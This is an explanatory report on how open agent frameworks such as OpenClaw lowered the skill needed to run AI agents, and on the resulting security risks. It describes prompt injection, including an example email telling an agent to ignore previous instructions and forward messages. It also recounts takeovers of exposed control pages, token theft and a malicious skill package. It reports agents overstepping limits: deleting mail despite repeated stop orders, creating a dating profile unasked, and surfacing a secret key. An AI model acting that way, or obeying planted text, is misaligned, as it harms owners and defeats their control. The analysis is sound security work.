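# Do open tools and cheap training make it easier to build unsafe AI agents?

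## What it takes to build an agent, and what "skill floor" means

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent takes a step, gets the result back, and continues until the job is done or it needs a decision from a person. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

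In 2022, building an agent was mostly research work that took programming, some knowledge of machine learning, and money. Since then, free software, downloadable models and design tools that accept plain English have taken over much of that work. A "skill floor" is the least skill a person needs to do something. Agents have an operating floor, which is the least skill people need to get one running and doing useful work, and a safety floor, which is the least skill they need to run one without exposing themselves or others to serious harm. The operating floor has clearly dropped, but it is not yet clear whether it has dropped faster than the safety floor.

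### The parts, and one morning's email

A model proposes each next step in text. A loop of ordinary program code uses tools to carry out the proposal, then feeds the result back to the model. Tools are programs that perform actions such as fetching a page, moving a file or sending a message. Memory keeps notes from one session to the next. Credentials are the passwords and access keys that let the tools into the owner's accounts, and permissions are the rules for which actions go ahead, which wait for approval and which are never allowed. All of this needs a machine to run on.

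The loop, tools, memory and permissions usually come together in one piece of software, called an agent framework, scaffolding or a harness. A familiar example is OpenClaw, a free assistant. According to the Australian research centre ADM+S, the developer Peter Steinberger built it as a "weekend project" and released it in November 2025.

Suppose an owner wants the morning's email sorted, with newsletters filed away and a draft reply to anything that needs one. In the execution model that Pirch and colleagues drew up from existing agents, the job would go roughly like this:

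1. At seven o'clock a timer wakes the framework. A message from the owner's phone would do the same.
2. The framework assembles a long text: standing instructions, its notes about the owner, a description of every available tool, and the task. This text opens a running list of messages.
3. The framework sends the list to the model, which returns a short structured request: use the mail tool, list the unread messages.
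4. The framework checks the request against the permissions, runs the mail tool with the owner's password, and adds the output to the list. There are twelve senders and subject lines.
5. The whole list, now longer, goes back to the model. The next request opens the fourth message, whose text joins the list too. It is a newsletter, so the request after that moves it to a folder.
6. The seventh message comes from the owner's landlord and needs an answer. The model drafts one and requests to send it. The owner has set sending to "needs approval", so the framework pauses and shows the owner the draft.
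7. Some twenty rounds later the model returns plain text with no tool request in it, and the loop ends. (It would also end if the framework hit its limit on rounds.) The owner gets a summary, and a line goes into memory: mail from the landlord is urgent.

The model only produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions on the mailbox, so the owner can put firm limits on those actions in that software.

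The running list holds the owner's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text, and the model has no reliable way to tell which carries authority. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of an email that tells the agent to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them to recognise such text and monitors traffic for attacks, but it tells customers that these defences are no guarantee. A mail filter with fixed rules does not have this problem, because it does not treat the contents of an email as instructions.

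### What each part demanded in 2022, and what supplies it now

The model was the hardest part. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) wanted OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. GPT-3 could not initially operate their text-only browser because it had not learned the format of a valid command. So the team built a graphical version for people to use, recorded about 6,000 demonstrations, and trained the model further on those. They also collected around 21,500 comparisons in which people picked the better of two answers.

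Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, and it costs a tiny fraction of the original training. WebGPT needed fine-tuning to work as an agent at all. In late 2026, the leading models are already trained to use tools, so builders fine-tune to change something about a model that already works.

Most builders rent their model from the company that made it and pay by the amount of text. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Frameworks generally work with both. *Agents Unleashed* describes OpenClaw as connecting to models from many developers, in the cloud or on the owner's hardware.

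An easier way to set up the loop appeared in October 2022. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) put worked examples into the prompt of Google's PaLM-540B model without changing the model itself. The researchers wrote at most six examples per task by hand, each a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations, and the model continued the pattern. This is recognisably the same cycle that sorts the inbox above. Setting it up still took researchers, who had to write the examples, program the tool, and decide after how many steps to give up (seven on one task, five on another).

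A stranger can now download the loop because developers changed how they build agents. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report from the United Nations University, describes two phases. In 2023 and 2024 developers mostly wrote workflows, which fixed the sequence of steps in code and called the model at set points. As models got better at planning, developers began to write harnesses instead, in which the code sets only the conditions under which the model picks its own steps. A harness does not depend on the task, so one group can write it and everyone can use it, whereas a workflow for sorting one firm's invoices is of little use to anybody else. By August 2026 OpenAI was inviting developers to build on Codex, its coding agent, as an "open agent harness".

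Some products hide even the harness. *OpenAI Makes it Easier to Build Agents—and Harder to Switch Models* (Holmes, October 2025) reports on Agent Builder, which lets OpenAI's customers set up an agent by describing it in plain English.

Developers also used to make an agent's tools by hand. Nakano and colleagues programmed about ten browser commands, and Yao and colleagues gave their model three actions on Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. Current frameworks come with tools for files, web pages and the command line, and owners add more through skill packages, which are shareable sets of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task. An OpenClaw installation includes dozens, among them one for reading and sending email. A skill package describes how to reach a goal, and the model picks the actual tool calls while it runs. Pirch and colleagues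 warn that people commonly mistake these packages for fixed procedures. The same package can lead to different actions on different days, so even an owner who reads all of it cannot know exactly what the agent will do.

An agent's memory and hardware have become almost trivial to provide. WebGPT started each step afresh, with only a written summary of the earlier steps, while current frameworks keep notes in plain text files that the owner can open and edit. A laptop is enough if the model runs elsewhere.

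Credentials and permissions hardly came up in those early systems, because an agent can read public web pages without a password, but an agent that sorts email needs access to an account. Software also handles most of the credential setup. For example, the setup in OpenClaw's *Getting started* finds and reuses a login the owner already has for another AI product. Permission controls also come ready-made, and Anthropic's products let users set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". But someone still has to choose the settings, because whether an agent may answer the landlord without asking depends on the owner's circumstances, which a default setting can't reliably anticipate.

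### The two floors

Installing OpenClaw takes one command and, by the project's own estimate, about five minutes. The skill floor for operating it is therefore low, though still some way above zero. Users need a terminal and a recent version of the Node.js programming environment. In *How to Build an Autonomous AI Agent with n8n and Decapod*, a tutorial for developers, Nathan (2026) admits to having struggled with the installation.

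The safety floor is harder to determine. In the security guide online in May 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers wrote that no "perfectly secure" setup exists and told owners to be deliberate about who can talk to the agent, where it may act and what it can touch. Making those choices well takes some knowledge of networks, user accounts and file permissions, and the guide is many pages long. How much an owner has to know also depends on what the agent can access. An owner needs to know very little to safely run an agent that only reads a calendar. Adding an inbox, a command line and a payment card raises the safety floor a lot but the operating floor very little.

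People are also more likely to notice that they lack the skill to install an agent than the skill to secure it. If the installation fails, nothing runs, but an agent left open to strangers still sorts email as well as before.

In 2022, building a working agent also taught the builder some of what was needed to make it safe. Someone who programmed a three-action Wikipedia tool knew exactly what the agent could reach. But many good programmers know little about security, and early agents were harmless partly because they could do so little.

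People whose skill lies between the operating floor and the safety floor can run an agent but cannot run it safely, so the number of people in that gap is the one to watch. It grows if the operating floor falls and the safety floor does not. It can also grow when both fall by the same amount, because far more people have a little technical skill than a lot, and a gap of the same width contains more of them lower down the scale. While the operating floor is falling, the number shrinks only if the safety floor falls considerably faster.

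Software can come with safeguards as well as features. OpenClaw promises "conservative defaults" on its *Security* page, as of October 2026, and provides a single command that checks whether an owner has departed from them. Microsoft went further with a design tool for Business Central, its business-management software. Lubenheimer's *Build Your Own Agent with the Custom Agent Designer* (2026) explains that users write an agent's instructions in plain English, but that as of August the agent ran only in a test copy of the system. A beginner's mistake there does no harm, but most people who install an agent at home want it to do real work, which it can't do in a test copy.

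### Two meanings of "unsafe", three kinds of builder

An agent can be unsafe because it does harm its builder did not intend, or because its builder made it to do harm. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes failure, vulnerability and abuse. Failure means that an agent misses its objective or reaches it in a harmful way. In a hypothetical example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Vulnerability means that an attacker can take over the agent, for example through prompt injection. Failure and vulnerability are both sources of unintended harm, while abuse means that somebody uses an agent to do harm on purpose.

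The white paper also names three parties who could each have prevented the plane ticket purchase: the model's developer, the deployer who builds a system around the model, and the user. Someone who installs a framework at home is both deployer and user. If they also fine-tune an open-weight model, they take on part of the developer's role, and several separate chances to catch a mistake then depend on one person.

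Someone building an agent to do harm can ignore the safety floor, but still has to meet the operating floor and get past the model's safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. A company that rents out its model controls the safeguards and can cut off a customer who works around them. It has no such control over an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the parameters can change them, including whatever in them produces the refusals, through fine-tuning or other methods.

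Novices may have enough skill to operate an agent but not know that managing it properly takes more. In a sceptical blog post, *Who is OpenClaw for?*, Chua attributes much of the enthusiasm for OpenClaw to people just above this level, who can install it but are "not technical enough to properly manage such a system". More knowledge or better defaults would help both groups.

A competent builder in a hurry knows how to restrict an agent's access but grants full access anyway, because approval requests are a nuisance, and plans to tighten it later. Anthropic notes that users sometimes tune out approval requests when a task produces dozens of them. Teaching this builder more about security would change little, and they would turn off a careful default once it got in the way.

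A person with bad intent gains from every drop in the operating floor, and a warning is of no use to them. They may be a novice, whose harmful agent is badly built and easy for others to take over. They may instead be an expert who could have written the whole agent unaided in 2022 and gains little from free software beyond saved time.

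## How ready-made agent software replaced programming skill

AutoGPT was the first free agent framework to become widely popular. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released it on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user typed in the agent's name and role, an objective and up to five goals. AutoGPT then had the model break the objective into smaller tasks, carried them out with tools for web browsing and files, and fed the results back to the model, without waiting for the user. Yao and colleagues had built a similar loop by hand five months earlier.

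Users no longer had to write a program, but they still had to know how to install one the way programmers do. AutoGPT ran in a development environment such as Docker and required a paid OpenAI account and an API key, a long password that lets software use the model at the account holder's expense.

Within two weeks, somebody had set up a copy called ChaosGPT and given it goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. It looked up nuclear weapons and insulted humankind on Twitter. It got no further, partly because searching, writing files and posting messages are far from enough to achieve any of those goals.

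AutoGPT also did badly at everyday tasks. It repeated subtasks endlessly because it lost track of what it had done, and it built on its own mistakes because nobody corrected them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the limited amount of text the model could take in at once. When Will Knight of *Wired* asked AutoGPT for a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one. Failed runs were also expensive. GPT-4 cost at least $0.03 per thousand tokens of input, or about 750 words, so fifty steps that each sent the model 6,000 words would have cost at least $12 for the input alone.

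Most observers concluded that AutoGPT was a promising idea but not ready. Avram Piltch wrote in *Tom's Hardware* that it might be "too autonomous to be useful", but expected better models to improve it. Clara Shih, an executive at the software company Salesforce, advised businesses to keep a person involved. ChaosGPT's owner intended harm and had a free framework, but lacked a model capable of doing much harm with it.

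The next frameworks were mainly for developers. CrewAI, which João Moura released in December 2023, lets a programmer define a group of agents in Python, give each a role and have them pass tasks to one another. It saved programmers a lot of work but was little help to people who could not program.

### An agent in a chat app

Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January it was called Clawdbot. It became Moltbot after trademark complaints from Anthropic, then OpenClaw three days later. UNU's *The Lobster in the Machine* quotes the investor Garry Tan, who described Steinberger as building it "essentially solo with AI agents". In February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project.

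OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, and a component called the gateway connects it to WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and other chat apps. The owner gives it work by sending a message, so anyone who can text already knows how to use it. The owner also does the first customisation by chatting with the agent. Pirch and colleagues explain that during this step, which users call "hatching", the new agent asks what its name should be, how it should write and how it should address its owner, and the software saves the answers in text files.

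By May 2026 online marketplaces offered more than a million skill packages. The agent can install them itself, or change its own code. In a trial described in Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a journalist forwarded some voice memos and asked for transcripts. The agent downloaded transcription software from GitHub, the site where programmers share code, installed it, and saved the finished text on the desktop. A person doing this by hand would have to find a program, judge whether to trust it, and get it to run. The agent took over all three steps, including the security decision about whether to trust the program.

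Interest in OpenClaw grew quickly at the end of January, when the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. OpenClaw had passed 100,000 stars on GitHub by around that time. It had about 247,000 on 2 March and more than 360,000 in May, when it was the sixth most-starred project on the site.

### An installation, before and after version 2.0

The five-minute installation of spring 2026 was a short series of terminal commands, but OpenClaw's setup reference from that time lists ten steps behind them. These are the ones that called for some understanding:

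1. The user pastes a line into the terminal, which downloads a script from the project's website and runs it immediately. The script can do almost anything the user's own account can do, so the user has to trust the website.
2. An early version of the installer then shows a security warning, with "no" as the preselected answer. It describes OpenClaw as a hobby project and tells people who are not comfortable with basic security to stay away. Those who continue choose a quick or a manual setup.
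3. The user picks a supplier for the model and usually pastes in an API key. Anyone who copies the key can spend the user's money, and the setup stores it unencrypted by default.
4. The gateway needs a network address and a way to check who is connecting. The quick setup accepts connections only from the same computer and creates an access token. Users who choose the manual setup, perhaps to reach the agent from elsewhere, have to know which other machines each option lets in.
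5. The user connects a chat app. WhatsApp needs only the scan of a code, but Telegram needs a token for a bot account, and Google Chat needs a credentials file. By default, a stranger who messages the agent receives a pairing code that the owner has to approve. The owner should understand that approving it lets that person give instructions to software with access to the owner's accounts.
6. The setup installs OpenClaw as a background service, so closing the window does not stop the agent.
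7. The setup offers skill packages and installs other software that they depend on. The user has to decide whether to trust the people who wrote them.

Users could set up the software without understanding much of the process. Codecademy's *Open Claw tutorial installation to first chat setup* has learners select the quick setup with the space bar and the Enter key, and says that this option "configures everything with safe defaults". Most of the remaining work was getting keys and tokens from other companies' websites.

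Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, removed or postponed most of these steps. According to OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1*, the setup first looks for AI access already on the computer, such as a ChatGPT or Claude login, an API key or a local model. It then checks that the model answers and opens a first conversation. Connecting a chat app is now optional and comes later. Users can do much of the remaining configuration by "talking to it", according to OpenClaw's announcement.

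OpenClaw's September update, *v2026.9.1*, reduced the quickest setup to a single choice on a machine with working AI access. A Mac app came out the same month. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Improves User Onboarding* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own post, describes the app as removing the need for the terminal, as a Windows installer had done since June.

A new owner may therefore never see a terminal, an API key or a port number. The security decisions are no easier, and the owner may now face them after the agent is working, when there is less reason to stop and think.

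Some of the changes protect beginners. Since version 2.0, the installer has required a password or token for any gateway that other machines can reach. The quick setup path in the September update doesn't install the background service, so the agent stops when its owner stops it in the terminal. But critics complained that version 2.0 had made OpenClaw easier to install without making it secure by default.

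Keeping an agent running also takes more skill than installing one. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports smooth upgrades for some users, but broken gateways, lost automations and login problems for others. DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, reported that an earlier update, in March, disabled many plugins, including one for the chat app WeChat. A novice whose agent breaks in this way needs help to get it running again.

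### Who runs these agents

Stars and downloads do not show how many agents are working or how many of their users are novices. A star is a bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can add without installing anything. A download may be a repeat installation, a developer's test or an abandoned attempt. Internet scans find running copies, but only those that outsiders can reach, and they reveal little about the owner's skill.

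The early users seem to have been mostly enthusiasts with some technical background. In Goldman (2026), *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, welcomed OpenClaw spreading among hobbyists first, because everyone could learn from their failures before companies adopted it. Users who appeared in the news fit that description, including Jack Luo, a computer science student whose agent created a dating profile for him without being told to. Version 2.0 had 933 contributors, 569 of them first-time, which also suggests a large technical following. But contributors and people in news stories are not a random sample of users.

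The best evidence of demand from less technical people is that others offer to install agents for them. Chua notes that on-site OpenClaw installation services exist. In *Why OpenClaw Feels Unsafe for Real Work (And How We're Fixing It)?*, the developer Rahumathulla reports hearing from people who liked OpenClaw but did not feel comfortable setting it up, and offers to launch it for them on an isolated server "with a few clicks". Rahumathulla had a product to promote, so this account is weak evidence of how many such people there are. It does show that people can get an agent without the skill to set up and run one themselves, if they can find someone who has that skill.

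Adoption was most visible in China, where users talked of "raising lobsters", after the project's mascot, and developers adapted OpenClaw to Chinese models and chat apps. According to DoNews headlines, Baidu launched a version for businesses on 22 March 2026, and Tencent's cloud division launched ClawPro on 2 April, promising companies a working agent in ten minutes. By 27 March, DoNews was already asking whether the whole nation's lobster-raising was progress or a commercial frenzy. Meanwhile, Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw's use in government offices and state-owned firms.

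Packages for the general public were often less simple than advertised. 3DM手游's *OpenClaw 小龙虾移动版* (2026), a June listing on a Chinese game-download site, offers an Android version of OpenClaw that ordinary users can supposedly pick up without complicated programming. The instructions require users to type commands, register an application on the developer site of the workplace chat app Feishu, and paste in a block of permissions. The listing's developer field is blank, so users are copying these permissions from a page that does not identify who made the software.

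The excitement in China had faded by September. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, reports that the United States now had more deployed copies. Official phone apps had done little to win over the public; Hale (2026), in *OpenClaw reveals iOS and Android mobile apps at last*, found that the first reviews were poor. Many beginners probably tried OpenClaw in 2026, but how many still have an agent running is unknown.

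### "Far too dangerous" without a command line

At the end of January 2026, an OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow wrote on the project's Discord server that it was "far too dangerous" for anyone who could not understand how to run a command line to use safely. IBTimes UK's *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network* reported the warning while the project was gaining tens of thousands of stars.

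OpenClaw's promotion, however, was aimed at everyone. Chua contrasts the pitch, a personal assistant that clears the inbox and checks in for flights, with the reality of managing a server process, configuring keys and auditing strangers' skill packages. The gap between the warning and the packaging then widened. The announcement of version 2.0 suggests having the agent watch for emails from the children's school, a use for busy parents rather than systems administrators. Since September, people who have never opened a terminal, the group Shadow told to stay away, have been able to install OpenClaw on a Mac.

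The maintainers could fairly reply that the software had changed a lot since January. Being able to use the command line was also a crude test of whether someone could use an agent safely, because pasting one line into a terminal takes no knowledge of security.

Expertise does not guarantee safety either. Willison (2026) reproduces an account by Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta. She had asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary, and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent started clearing out old mail and carried on while Yue repeatedly told it to stop.

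The need to use a terminal probably turned away many people who knew nothing about security, because it turned away people who knew little about computers. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, published a sponsored post by the training company QA that calls this kind of technical competence a "natural control", which easier packaging has since removed. QA has an interest in saying that people need training, but the effect it describes is plausible. Better defaults can replace some of the protection this barrier gave, but not the judgement of someone who would have looked at the list of permissions and decided not to use the agent at all.

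### What came from the software and what came from the models

AutoGPT ran essentially the same loop in 2023 as the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined in 2026. OpenClaw adds an outer loop that waits for messages and timers, so the agent is always available instead of working through one objective. It also adds lasting memory, chat apps and skill packages. These additions make it usable by a beginner and give it access to much of the owner's life.

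An agent's ability to get work done depends mostly on its model, rather than on the ready-made software that runs it. AutoGPT's typical failures, such as repeating steps and inventing facts, came largely from the model. In 2023, a reviewer who used AutoGPT to research laptops got a more thorough report with GPT-4 than with the older GPT-3.5. That was a single informal trial, but Pirch and colleagues also credit longer context and better tool use for agents' ability to work through longer tasks with little help. By August 2026, new OpenClaw installations that used an OpenAI account ran GPT-5.6 by default.

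A proper test would run AutoGPT's original code with a 2026 model, and OpenClaw with the original GPT-4. The 2023 failures suggest that the old code would do useful work with the new model, while OpenClaw would be easy to set up but would get stuck with the old one. Newer models still have some of the old weaknesses. Yue's agent lost its instruction because models can still handle only a limited amount of text, which was Karpathy's explanation for AutoGPT's troubles.

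The timing also suggests that free software was not enough by itself. From March 2023, anyone could download a working agent loop, and AutoGPT was the most popular new project on GitHub soon after its release. Nearly three years passed before companies would install a free general-purpose agent for the public.

The two causes are hard to separate fully, because better models have also replaced some of the skill that setup used to require. An owner can configure an agent by talking to it only if the model understands the request and changes the right setting. In the journalist's trial, the transcription software needed no installation guide because the model could work out the steps.

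Closed products have also become easy to use. InfoQ compares OpenClaw with ChatGPT Agent and Grok Bot, which run on their makers' computers and so don't require this kind of installation. OpenClaw gives users more control, since they can choose the model and keep their data on their own machines, but they also have to do more of the security work themselves rather than leave it to a company.

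## Unsafe default settings and add-ons from strangers

That security work starts with deciding who can reach the agent. OpenClaw's gateway, which connects the agent to chat apps, also provides a control page in the browser where the owner can chat with the agent and change its settings. Anyone who has full access to this page can give the agent orders. An exposed instance is a running copy of an agent whose control page can be reached from the public internet. There were tens of thousands of these in 2026, even though OpenClaw's quick setup accepts connections only from the owner's computer.

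### How private agents ended up on the public internet

OpenClaw's early design assumed that anyone using the owner's computer was the owner. According to *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the gateway exempted connections from the same machine from strict login checks. This is convenient and fairly safe on a laptop at home, because outsiders can't normally reach the address a computer uses to connect to itself.

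Many owners, however, wanted to open the control page from anywhere. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz, who works for the security ratings company Bitsight, repeated their steps on a private copy. The owner rents a small server, which can cost as little as $5, installs OpenClaw there, and sets the gateway to accept connections from other machines. The browser then shows an error because the connection is not encrypted. The error message lists a private network as the safe solution, but also a setting that turns off part of the check. An owner who has never heard of private networks will probably try the setting.

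Owners who did this still needed a password or token to get in. But the software did not check how strong it was, and Cruz found that the single letter "a" was enough.

Other owners placed an ordinary web server in front of the gateway to pass visitors' requests along. This is a standard hosting technique, but every request reaches the gateway from its own machine, so a stranger's visit looks local and gets the exemption meant for the owner. According to Cruz, this can leave an instance completely open, with no login required.

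Setting up a web server takes more skill than changing one setting, and Cruz expects that this deterred less experienced users. If so, some of the most dangerous mistakes came from people with far more skill than they needed to run an agent. They knew how to host a website but didn't know how the gateway treated local connections.

Until the end of January 2026, owners could also choose to run the gateway without a password or token. The first release under the name OpenClaw removed that option. However, Cruz saw the number of copies under the previous name, Moltbot, keep rising after the change, for unclear reasons. The fix doesn't protect people who install an old version, perhaps by following an out-of-date tutorial.

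The software also kept credentials and the agent's notes in unencrypted files, so anyone who could read them could use the accounts. Cruz tested this by asking the agent on the private copy for its configuration file, which did not contain the key to the Anthropic account billed for the model. When Cruz asked again, the agent ran a series of commands to search the likely places and displayed the key. Encrypting the files would have made theft harder, but an agent must be able to use its keys, so someone who controls it may be able to use them too.

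Sources disagree about whether the default setting was unsafe. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, writes that OpenClaw accepted connections from all networks unless the owner restricted it. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes the default as local only, as do Cruz and OpenClaw's own setup reference. *ASTELD* (2026) offers a possible explanation: cloud installations and badly configured Docker packages often opened the gateway to the internet, so owners who used them could have had an open gateway without choosing it. On balance, the default on a laptop was reasonable, but it was easy to change, and the software did little to stop owners from changing it in a dangerous way.

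### Counting exposed instances

Censys, which scans the whole public internet, searched its data for the title of OpenClaw's control page. Cruz scanned OpenClaw's usual port, the numbered channel it listens on, once a day for almost two weeks. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a public dashboard that is updated every 15 minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the dashboard's first total, and Constantinescu gives a later one.

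Two later counts use Censys data. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) uses a small security blog's own search. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports the most recent figure, from Censys' annual report in October.

| Date in 2026 | Exposed instances | Source | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
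| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Control pages with one of the two older titles |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Cruz | Different copies seen on one port, added up over daily scans |
| About 9 February | 40,214 | Infosecurity Magazine | Copies on 28,663 internet addresses |
| 12 February | Over 135,000 | Constantinescu | SecurityScorecard's updated total |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts | Copies that answered on any of four ports |
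| July | Over 54,000 | Sabin | Control panels found by Censys |

Growth explains much of the difference between the early counts. Censys's count rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week, and SecurityScorecard noted that its total kept climbing, whereas exposure to a newly found flaw usually falls as owners install the fix.

The methods also differ. Cruz's total includes copies that were online for only a day, so it is higher than the number running at any one time, but it leaves out anyone who used a different port. Censys's published search looked for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it would have missed pages that already had the new name. A single internet address can also host several copies. CyberDesserts warns that two ways of recognising the software can give results that differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day.

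This makes some of the larger claims hard to interpret. *ASTELD* repeats reports of more than 500,000 internet-facing instances in late March, about eight times what CyberDesserts found at the end of that month. CyberDesserts compares its own count with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. Some owners probably closed their gateways after the bad publicity, but comparing two companies' scans can't show how many.

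It is safer to compare Censys's counts only with each other, although its searches were not identical. By those counts, exposure roughly tripled between January and March and was slightly lower by July. OpenClaw was still gaining popularity over the spring, at least as measured by GitHub stars, so perhaps a smaller share of its owners were leaving their control pages exposed. Many early users may also have switched their agents off. The July count was taken before version 2.0, so it can't be used to judge whether the newer installer helped.

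### A reachable page is not a compromised agent

Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* points out that people use "exposed" to mean different things. A control page may be reachable from the internet, a scanner may be able to recognise it as OpenClaw, or a stranger may be able to use it without logging in. Only the last means unrestricted access. Most of the pages Censys found in January could be loaded by anyone but required a token to use.

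SecurityScorecard also estimated how many instances ran software with known flaws. Infosecurity Magazine gives the share as 63%, and says that 12,812 instances were open to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine. That is 32% of the 40,214 instances reported in the same article. SecurityScorecard's own article gives 35.4%. The 63% may be based on a different definition or an earlier total, so a third is the more cautious estimate of the share that attackers could have taken over.

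Even that third had not necessarily been attacked. SecurityScorecard linked 549 instances to earlier breaches. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) presents this as a sign that some of these systems were already compromised. But cloud companies reassign internet addresses, so an address's link to a breach may come from a previous customer's activity.

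There is better evidence that attackers were looking for OpenClaw. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on its usual port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried to trick the model with hidden instructions, while the more sophisticated ones ignored it and targeted the gateway. On 31 March, CyberDesserts found 9,993 internet addresses probing the same port, and the monitoring service GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs use this port too, so not all of the probes were aimed at OpenClaw.

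MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues methods of attack, gives the clearest account of what a stranger could do. On 25 January a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages on the public internet. The researcher read the agent's configuration file, which held the credentials for several connected applications, then typed requests into the chat window to have the agent run commands through its skill packages. This gave the researcher full administrator rights inside the container, the sealed-off environment in which the software was running.

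PromptRiskDB's *Exposed ClawdBot Control Interfaces Leads to Credential Access and Execution*, a copy of MITRE's case record, identifies the researcher as Jamieson O'Reilly and classifies the case as an exercise rather than a criminal attack. The case shows that a takeover was possible, but not how often one happened. In its wider investigation, MITRE rated most of the techniques as "demonstrated" and only a few as "realized", its term for methods seen in real attacks.

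MITRE argues that the most dangerous attacks on such platforms may not depend on low-level bugs. In O'Reilly's case, the agent's ordinary features were enough, because it stored keys, accepted requests in plain English and ran commands. MITRE also noted that the software did not require approval for destructive operations such as deleting files or sending data elsewhere. An approval step could stop an attacker who had only planted instructions in something the agent read, but not one who already controlled the page and could approve their own requests.

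### A flaw that affected careful owners too

An owner who kept the gateway closed to the internet and chose a strong token could still be at risk. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, describes a problem in every version before 2026.1.29. The software took a gateway address from a web link, connected to it without asking, and sent it the owner's access token.

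An attacker could therefore create a link to their own server and wait for an owner to click it. With the token, they could connect to the owner's gateway and change its settings. According to MITRE, they could turn off confirmation requests, leave the restricted environment and run commands on the machine itself, all within milliseconds of the click. This worked even on instances that accepted only local connections, according to GitLab's copy of the security advisory, because the victim's own browser made the outside connection.

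*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) explains that a stolen login is worse here than in other software because access to the gateway is closely tied to the power to make the agent act. A thief with this token got an assistant with the owner's permissions, not just access to stored data such as photos.

Internet scans could not count the people at risk from this flaw, because many of their agents were not visible from the internet. Better network settings would not have protected these people, so they had to install the update, which was already available when the NVD published its entry on 1 February. SiliconANGLE reported on 9 February that only a minority of exposed systems were running the latest release. Later updates sometimes broke people's agents, which gave owners a reason to put off installing them.

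This was one of many flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, and another 150 followed in the last two weeks of February while the maintainers were still fixing the earlier ones. The count is high partly because anyone can inspect OpenClaw's code and its popularity attracted researchers, so it doesn't show that OpenClaw had more flaws than a closed product. But OpenClaw's owners still had to keep up with several advisories a day.

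Problems with access were also common in user reports, making up 35.3% of the weaknesses that *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) identified there.

### Skill packages from strangers

An owner who installs a skill package instead of writing a tool depends on the package's author, the marketplace that checks it, and whatever they notice before installing.

OpenClaw's official marketplace is ClawHub. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, as of November 2026 anyone with an old enough GitHub account can upload a package there. In May, OpenClaw's rules required accounts to be at least one week old, a limit meant to slow abuse without keeping out honest authors. Publishing a package takes one command, as does installing one.

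ClawHub scans each package automatically and shows the result on the package's public page, but nobody has to read a package before it appears. ClawHub may withdraw a package that fails the scan. Moderators can hide packages that users report, and can ban the uploaders.

MITRE found that packages ran with all of the agent's privileges and could write directly to its long-term memory. A package for filing newsletters could read the landlord's emails, use any other connected account, and leave instructions that would still be there a week later. A phone app normally has to ask before it can read a person's contacts or location, but these packages received all of the agent's access at once.

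On 26 January, researchers demonstrated the danger by publishing a package with a hidden instruction that let them run code on the user's computer. They exploited a weakness in the marketplace to make the package look trustworthy, and its download count passed 4,000 within an hour. Popularity is one of the few signals a beginner can use to judge a package, but in this case it was no indication of safety.

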